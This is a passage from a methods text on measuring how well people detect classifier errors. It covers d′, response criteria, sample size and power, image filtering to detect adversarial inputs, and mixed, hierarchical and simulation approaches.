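The radiologists differ much more in c than in d′, although 24 errors are too few for precise estimates. Radiologist 2 accepted nearly everything. On the 12 X-rays with a lesion and no box, this radiologist found 8 lesions in the session without boxes and 2 in the session with boxes. The other two found slightly more in the session with boxes. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest and looked at the smallest part of the lungs in both sessions, so the habit of searching quickly did not come from the boxes. That habit may have made this radiologist more inclined to follow them.

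### Images without fine detail

A display can also remove part of the information in the image itself. *Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this to detect adversarial images with very slight alterations. Its filter uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves carry the main shapes, and fine waves carry texture and sharp edges. The filter keeps a chosen proportion of the waves in each direction, starting with the broadest, and rebuilds the image from those.

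Liu and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise objects in filtered images. Fifty participants named the objects in 300 such images, made from 30 unaltered photographs. They were right 96.5% of the time when the filter kept 60% of the waves in each direction (36% of the total), and 98.7% of the time when it kept 90% in each direction.

The test was lenient because people could name up to five objects per image and needed only one match. They also saw each of the 30 photographs about ten times across the 300 images, so they could have recognised a heavily filtered version after seeing a clearer one. Still, the small difference between the two levels suggests that people hardly need the finest detail to name everyday objects, though such detail might matter far more for spotting a hairline fracture.

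Networks depend on this detail more than people do, and Liu and colleagues used the difference to detect attacks. Their program gives the network each image before and after filtering, and reports an attack if the label changes. The signal here is an altered image, and the detector is the program. With 90% of the waves kept in each direction, it caught 98.2% of altered images in a set of small pictures and wrongly reported 3% of the unaltered ones, for a d′ of 4.0. With only 50% kept, it still caught 96.2% but wrongly reported 34%, and d′ fell to 2.2, because the filter had begun to remove detail that the network needed to label images correctly.

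Liu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the network's labels, so their 96.5% does not measure error detection. A filtered image contains only information that was already in the original, so on its own it can help a reviewer only by making something easier to notice. She learns more if she also sees the network's label for the filtered image. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a daisy "jaguar" and the filtered version "daisy", while both look like the same daisy to her. The first label must have depended on detail that she hardly uses, which is a reason to doubt it.

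This comparison would give reviewers a hint about each image, but its value would depend on the kind of error. Filtering removes the fine alterations in an adversarial image, so the label usually changes. A network that labels a husky "wolf" because of its overall shape will probably give the filtered image the same label. A reviewer who takes the unchanged label as a sign that it is correct would then be more likely to accept the error.

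The opposite filter would keep only the fine detail. If the filtered image looked meaningless to the reviewer but the network still gave it the same label, she would know the fine detail was enough to produce that label. But networks may also use such detail when they are right, so her d′ would improve only if the label stayed the same more often when it was wrong. An experiment could test both filters by showing different groups the original image, the filtered one, or both, along with the network's label for each image shown, and counting how many wrong and right labels each group flags. It would need to include ordinary mistakes as well as adversarial ones, since a filter designed for attacks may not help with the errors reviewers usually face.

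## How few trials, people or images limit the conclusions

An experiment on hints or displays has three sources of sampling uncertainty. Each reviewer judges a limited number of outputs, the researcher tests a limited number of reviewers, and the images come from a much larger supply. Enlarging one sample does little to reduce the uncertainty from the other two.

### How precisely a test measures one reviewer

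Take the reviewer who flagged 12 of 20 wrong outputs and 8 of 80 right ones, for a d′ of 1.53. If she judged another 100 outputs with the same skill and the same criterion, chance alone would probably give her a different score. Gourevitch and Galanter published an approximate formula for this variation in 1967:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [N(wrong) × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N(right) × φ(z(F))²]

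N(wrong) and N(right) are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the test, and φ is the height of the normal curve. For this reviewer, the two terms are 0.080 and 0.037. Their sum is 0.117, and its square root, 0.34, is the standard error of her d′. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.86 to 2.21, so her true sensitivity could be mediocre or very good.

The next table keeps her hit rate at 0.60 and her false-alarm rate at 0.10 but changes the numbers of outputs.

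| Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.59 | 0.37 to 2.70 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.34 | 0.86 to 2.21 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.94 to 2.12 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.29 | 0.97 to 2.10 |

Adding 900 correct outputs to the original test lowers the standard error of d′ only from 0.34 to 0.29, because the hit rate still depends on 20 classifier errors. With five errors, the standard error would still be 0.57 with unlimited correct outputs. When errors are rare, d′ is therefore imprecise however many correct outputs a reviewer sees.

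The standard error of c is half that of d′, because c is half the sum of the same two z-values. In the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the first two radiologists differed by 0.42 in d′ and by 1.57 in c. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.52 and 0.26, so chance could easily explain the difference in d′ but not the difference in c. On those X-rays, the two radiologists clearly differed in how readily they overruled the boxes, but may have been equally good at noticing wrong ones.

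The formula is less reliable in short tests. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, instead calculated the variance of d′ directly from the probability of every combination of hits and false alarms a person could produce. For the reviewer above, this gives a standard error of 0.36 instead of 0.34. Miller found that the usual 95% interval is quite accurate for d′ values up to 2.5 if the test has at least 50 to 100 outputs of each kind.

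Researchers must also put observed rates into the formula, since they don't know the true ones. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated the consequences 100,000 times for each of 72 combinations of sensitivity, criterion and test length. When the true d′ was 3, c was 0.5 or −0.5 and the test had 30 trials of each kind, Gourevitch and Galanter's formula gave a variance that was on average 2.4 times too large. Miller's method was never more than 18% off.

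### Short tests and corrected scores

Few trials also bias d′, because rates of 0 and 1 become common and need correction. Suppose a test has five wrong and five right outputs and a reviewer gets all ten right. The log-linear rule changes her hit rate to 5.5/6 and her false-alarm rate to 0.5/6, which gives a d′ of 2.77, the highest possible score on this test. If the researcher corrects only rates of 0 and 1, the highest possible score is 2.56.

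Such a ceiling makes real differences look smaller. With the log-linear rule and no response bias, people whose true d′ is 2 would average 1.75 on this test, and people whose true d′ is 3 would average 2.31, so the measured difference would be 0.56 instead of 1.

In longer tests the bias can go the other way. Miller calculated the average d′ that unbiased people would obtain if the researcher replaced only the extreme rates:

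| True d′ | 8 of each kind | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.13 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 3.48 | 3.88 | 4.09 | 4.12 |

Someone with a true d′ of 4 who judges 8 outputs of each kind will score lower on average than someone with a true d′ of 3 who judges 16 of each. Discarding people with extreme rates does not help, because this also biases the average.

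Comparing conditions with different numbers of trials is therefore risky. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments, each with 40 people whose true d′ was 2.56. Half judged 20 signals and 20 non-signals, and the other half judged 80 of each. The group with the shorter test scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance should have produced this result in 2.5%. A researcher could have the same problem when comparing 20 outputs seen with a hint to 80 seen without one, or a filtered display of 170 X-rays to the full set of 1,000.

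The choice of correction matters little in a long test, but researchers disagree about which to use in a short one. Suero and colleagues prefer to correct only extreme rates. One of their reasons is that the simulations that favoured the log-linear rule used extreme criteria, which they consider unrealistic.

Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* had ten training trials and ten test trials per person. If a theme was present on half of the trials in each phase, the log-linear limit of 2.77 applies to each phase. Individual scores would also have varied a great deal by chance. An unbiased person with a true d′ of 1 would score 0.94 on average in one phase, with a standard deviation of 0.75. More trials would have lengthened a session that already took a median of 35 minutes. At the same pace, 100 trials would take almost three hours.

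### How many people to test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hint raises d′ by 0.3. For an unbiased reviewer whose d′ rises from 1.5 to 1.8, this means catching 82% of the errors instead of 77%, and flagging 18% of the right outputs instead of 23%. One group sees the hint and another does not. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

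The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's statistical power). If d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.9, n is about 140 per group, or 280 people in all.

A standard deviation of 0.9 is realistic, since d′ for sorting the images had a standard deviation of 0.83 without labels and 0.90 with them among Peters and Scharlau's participants. On trials with a wrong label, the standard deviation was 1.56, and with that much variation each group would need about 420 people.

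These numbers assume that the researcher knows each person's d′ exactly. Error from a short test adds to the differences between people, so the variance in the formula becomes 0.9² plus the squared standard error. Testing the same people with and without the hint removes most of the 0.9², because each person is compared with themselves. The error in the two scores remains, along with any variation in how much people gain from the hint. The next table assumes that these gains have a standard deviation of 0.3, that a fifth of the outputs are wrong, and that the hit and false-alarm rates are about 0.60 and 0.10.

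| Outputs per person in each condition | People needed with two separate groups | People needed if everyone does both |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 446 | 90 |
| 100 | 324 | 29 |
| 400 | 294 | 13 |

The figures in the first row are approximate because five errors are too few for the formula, and the last design would need one or two more people to allow for the small sample. Longer tests substantially reduce the number of people needed if everyone does both conditions, but only slightly if each condition has a separate group, because most of the uncertainty then comes from differences between reviewers. With 100 outputs per condition, using separate groups requires 32,400 judgements, compared with 5,800 if everyone does both conditions.

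The second design does not suit every hint. A reviewer cannot forget a warning, so the condition without it would have to come first, and practice could then explain any improvement. For a confidence score or a heat map, half the people can start with the hint and half without it. The researcher also needs different images for the two conditions, because people may remember the first set.

Benk and Miller had an average of 58 people in each group. If the true values of d′ varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing two such groups with 20 trials per person would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.4 or more. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the difference would have to be above 0.5. A hint that raised d′ by 0.3 would be useful in many jobs, but this study would probably not have detected its effect.

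### What a non-significant result means

A study that tests 20 people with a hint and 20 without it, on 100 outputs each, has about one chance in six of finding a significant difference if the hint really raises d′ by 0.3. If the group with the hint scores 0.1 higher, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the hint may do serious harm or raise d′ by more than twice the assumed 0.3. The researcher can report that the effect was not significant, but can't conclude that the hint doesn't help.

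Small studies also mislead when they find a significant effect. In this one, the observed gain has to be at least 0.62, twice the true gain, to be significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will think the hint works much better than it does.

*Current Sample Size Conventions* argues that power is useful for planning a study, but that estimates and confidence intervals are more informative once the study is complete. To show that a hint is useless, a researcher should first choose the smallest gain worth having, such as 0.3, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. With 162 people in each group, the interval would extend about 0.2 on either side of the estimate, so an observed difference near zero would rule out a gain of 0.3.

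### Larger samples cannot rescue the wrong index

Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008), in *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures*, examined the opposite mistake of reporting a difference in sensitivity when none exists. They ran large computer simulations of experiments with two conditions and compared the conditions with t tests. Power was similar for all the measures, which included d′, A′ and percent correct, but false positives were often unacceptably common. False positives were rarest when the measure's assumptions suited the data.

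In an earlier example with a z-ROC slope of 0.6, a reviewer's d′ seemed to fall by 0.30 when only her criterion had moved. If a warning has this effect on everyone, a study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3 will wrongly report a loss of sensitivity about 80% of the time. Doubling the number of people would make this false conclusion almost certain.

Hints and warnings often change the criterion, so this problem deserves as much attention as sample size. With confidence ratings, the researcher can estimate the slope and use d_a instead of d′. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein recommend this switch for recognition memory research in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, where they compare the false-positive rates of several measures on real data. If a study has only flags and acceptances, the researcher can at least recalculate the result with slopes such as 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A change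 in sensitivity that disappears at a plausible slope may only be a change in criterion.

### Images are a sample too

A t test on people's d′ scores shows whether a result would probably hold for other people who judged the same images, but not whether it would hold for other images.

The difference matters because a single image can have a large effect. A few of the 48 patterns produced much of the agreement that Zhou and Firestone found, and one difficult table may have produced most of the false alarms in the study by Beck and colleagues. Testing almost 2,800 people could not make up for having only seven tables that counted.

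A study with many images can still depend on a few. In each of Kunar's experiments, 20 people made 4,000 judgements of mammograms that contained a cancer. Kunar had copied all the cancers from four cases, so each cancer appeared about 25 times per condition, on different breasts. The results may not hold for cancers that look different from those four. Kunar's power calculation gave a minimum of 12 people for a standardised effect of 0.25, but it did not allow for the cancers coming from only four cases. In Peters and Scharlau's second session, 131 people made 28,296 judgements, but of only two sets of 216 images.

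A rough calculation shows how having too few images limits a study's power. Suppose a hint raises d′ by 0.3 on average, and its effect on the z-value has a standard deviation of 0.5 between images. If everyone judges the same 10 wrong and 40 right outputs, the variance from the images is 0.5² × (1/10 + 1/40), which gives a standard error of 0.18. Adding people doesn't reduce this error, so the study's power can't exceed about 40%. With 40 wrong and 160 right outputs, the standard error from the images falls to 0.09 and the limit on power rises to 92%.

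A mixed model includes both sources of uncertainty. It extends the probit regression for hints by adding terms for each person (P) and each image (I):

z(probability of flagging) = b₀ + P₀ + I₀ + (b₁ + P₁) × wrong + (b₂ + P₂ + I₂) × hint + (b₃ + P₃) × wrong × hint

P₀ is high for a person who flags readily, and P₁ is high for a person who is good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. P₂ and P₃ let the hint's effects vary from person to person. I₀ is high for an image whose label looks wrong to most people, and I₂ lets the hint's effect vary from image to image. The model treats each of these terms as normally distributed around zero and estimates its standard deviation. The coefficient b₃ is still the hint's average effect on d′, but its standard error now accounts for the somewhat different results that other people and images would have given. If the researcher leaves out I₂, the interval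 around b₃ will be too narrow.

The d′ from such a model describes a typical person judging typical images. It is larger than a d′ from pooled counts, so the two are not directly comparable. If I₀ has a standard deviation of 0.7, for example, a d′ of 1.5 in the model corresponds to about 1.2 in the pooled counts.

Good study design reduces the problem. If half of the people see each image with the hint and the other half see it without, differences in how hard the images are largely cancel out. The researcher can also give each person a different random selection from a large pool of images. If a hundred people each judge the classifier's outputs for 100 images from a pool of 1,000, they do no more work than if they all judged the same 100, but the result is based on ten times as many images.

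### Estimating everyone together

Hierarchical models use everyone's data to inform each person's estimate. Peters and Scharlau's Bayesian version assumes that d′ is normally distributed within a group, with an unknown mean and spread, and assumes the same of c. Before seeing the data, the researcher has to state which means and spreads are plausible. Peters and Scharlau gave the group's mean d′ a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.9, which was deliberately broad because the most extreme scores possible with 216 images were about −5.2 and 5.2. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of values in proportion to how well each fit both the data and these starting assumptions. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.

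The effect on an individual is easiest to see if the group's mean and spread are already known. Each estimate is then a weighted average of the person's own score and the group mean, and the person's own score has the weight:

(standard deviation between people)² / [(standard deviation between people)² + (standard error)²]

Suppose the group has a mean d′ of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 from 20 wrong and 80 right outputs has a standard error of 0.34, so her own score gets a weight of 0.87 and her estimate becomes 1.40. If the same score came from 5 wrong and 95 right outputs, the weight would be 0.70 and the estimate 1.22.

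This is why Peters and Scharlau chose the method. Their participants saw about four times as many right labels as wrong ones, so d′ is less certain for trials with a wrong label, and the model accounts for this. The model is less suitable if the group mixes, say, experts and people who are guessing, because the group average then describes neither.

A hierarchical model does not automatically generalise beyond the people tested. Peters and Scharlau report that d′ improved between sessions by 0.85 (interval 0.78 to 0.93) with the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 (0.82 to 0.95) with the neutral one. With groups of 61 and 70 people, the limited number of trials alone would produce intervals about this wide. The intervals therefore seem to describe how much these particular people improved. If true improvements varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.7, the interval for the effect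 of the instruction on people in general would be about −0.28 to 0.20. The same caution applies to their finding that the sceptical group gained 0.13 less from correct labels.

The small number of people also helps to explain why the study's four experiments disagreed. Each experiment had about 33 people, or about 16 per instruction. On the same assumption, chance alone could move the difference between the instructions by 0.5 in either direction.

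### The case for testing a few people thoroughly

In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend experiments in which a few people each complete a very large number of trials. By then, a project to repeat 100 published psychology studies had failed to reproduce the results of about two thirds of them, and some journals had begun rejecting studies with small samples. Smith and Little argue that psychology's problems also include weak measurement, vague theories and poor control over what makes people's results vary, and that larger samples fix none of these.

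Their main example is vision science, where papers often report data from two or three observers, sometimes members of the laboratory. They see no sign in that field of a replication crisis like the one in social and cognitive psychology. Each observer is in effect a complete experiment, so a study of three people includes two replications. They also note that Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself. An average across many people may not describe any of them. If a hint raises d′ by 0.6 for half of the reviewers and lowers it by 0.6 for the rest, a large study that reports only the average will find no effect.

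The approach suits some questions about error detection well because signal detection theory makes numerical predictions for individuals. For example, it predicts that a reviewer's d′ for spotting errors equals her own d′ on the task if her evidence is independent of the classifier's. If one person judges 2,000 outputs with a hint and 2,000 without it, and a fifth of them are wrong, the standard error of the change in d′ is about 0.11. That gives 80% power to detect a change of 0.3. Kyonka's *Tutorial* explains how to plan power for such small samples.

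Smith and Little's argument depends on conditions that many studies of reviewers do not meet. Vision scientists can rely on a few observers partly because people perform similarly on their tasks, but people who check classifiers differ a lot, as the radiologists who read the chest X-rays did. Even if all five people in a study benefit from a hint, the share of the population that benefits could be as low as 55%. Kunar warns that studies of mammogram readers, some with only two or three readers, may lack statistical power for a similar reason.

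Thousands of trials also require thousands of images with known right answers, since someone who sees a picture repeatedly may start to recognise it. Practice may change how a member of the public reviews images, and a researcher cannot test a warning 2,000 times on the same person if people would normally read it once, at the start of a job. Testing few people over many trials is therefore best for finding out how a lasting hint, such as a confidence score, affects trained reviewers. A researcher who wants to know how a hospital's staff would respond on average needs to test many of them. Smith and Little accept that the best design is often somewhere in between.

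### Choosing the numbers by simulation

No simple formula covers corrections, unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs, and differences between both people and images. A researcher can instead invent the data many times on a computer and see how often the planned analysis gives the right answer:

1. Choose the smallest change in d′ worth detecting, such as 0.3, and the share of outputs that will be wrong.
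2. Take plausible averages for d′ and c from a pilot study or earlier research. Do the same for the standard deviations between people and between images, including how much the hint's effect varies.
3. Pick a number of people, a number of wrong and right outputs per person, and a number of images in the pool. Decide who sees which image with the hint.
4. Draw a d′, a c and a gain from the hint for each simulated person, and a shift for each image. The probability of a flag is Φ(½d′ − c + shift) for a wrong output and Φ(−½d′ − c + shift) for a right one. With the hint, the person's gain is added to d′, and the image's own response to the hint is added to the shift. Draw a flag or an acceptance with that probability.
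5. Analyse the invented data exactly as planned for the real data, with the same exclusions, corrections and model. Record the estimate, its interval and whether the result is significant.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, and with 1,000 repetitions an estimate of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.
7. Set the true change in d′ to zero but let the hint change c, and run everything again. Try a z-ROC slope of 0.6 as well as 1, by dividing the quantity in brackets for wrong outputs by 1/0.6. If many more than 5% of the results are significant, choose a different index or collect confidence ratings.
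8. Change the three sample sizes and keep the cheapest combination that has enough power and a narrow enough interval.

By the earlier formulas, 29 people who each judged 100 outputs in both conditions seemed to be enough to detect a gain of 0.3. But if everyone sees the same 200 outputs and the hint's effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the power is only about 59%. Raising it to 80% takes about 89 people, or about 43 if the pool is doubled to 400 images and each person still judges 200. The choice depends on whether it costs more to recruit another 46 reviewers or to establish the right answers for another 200 images.
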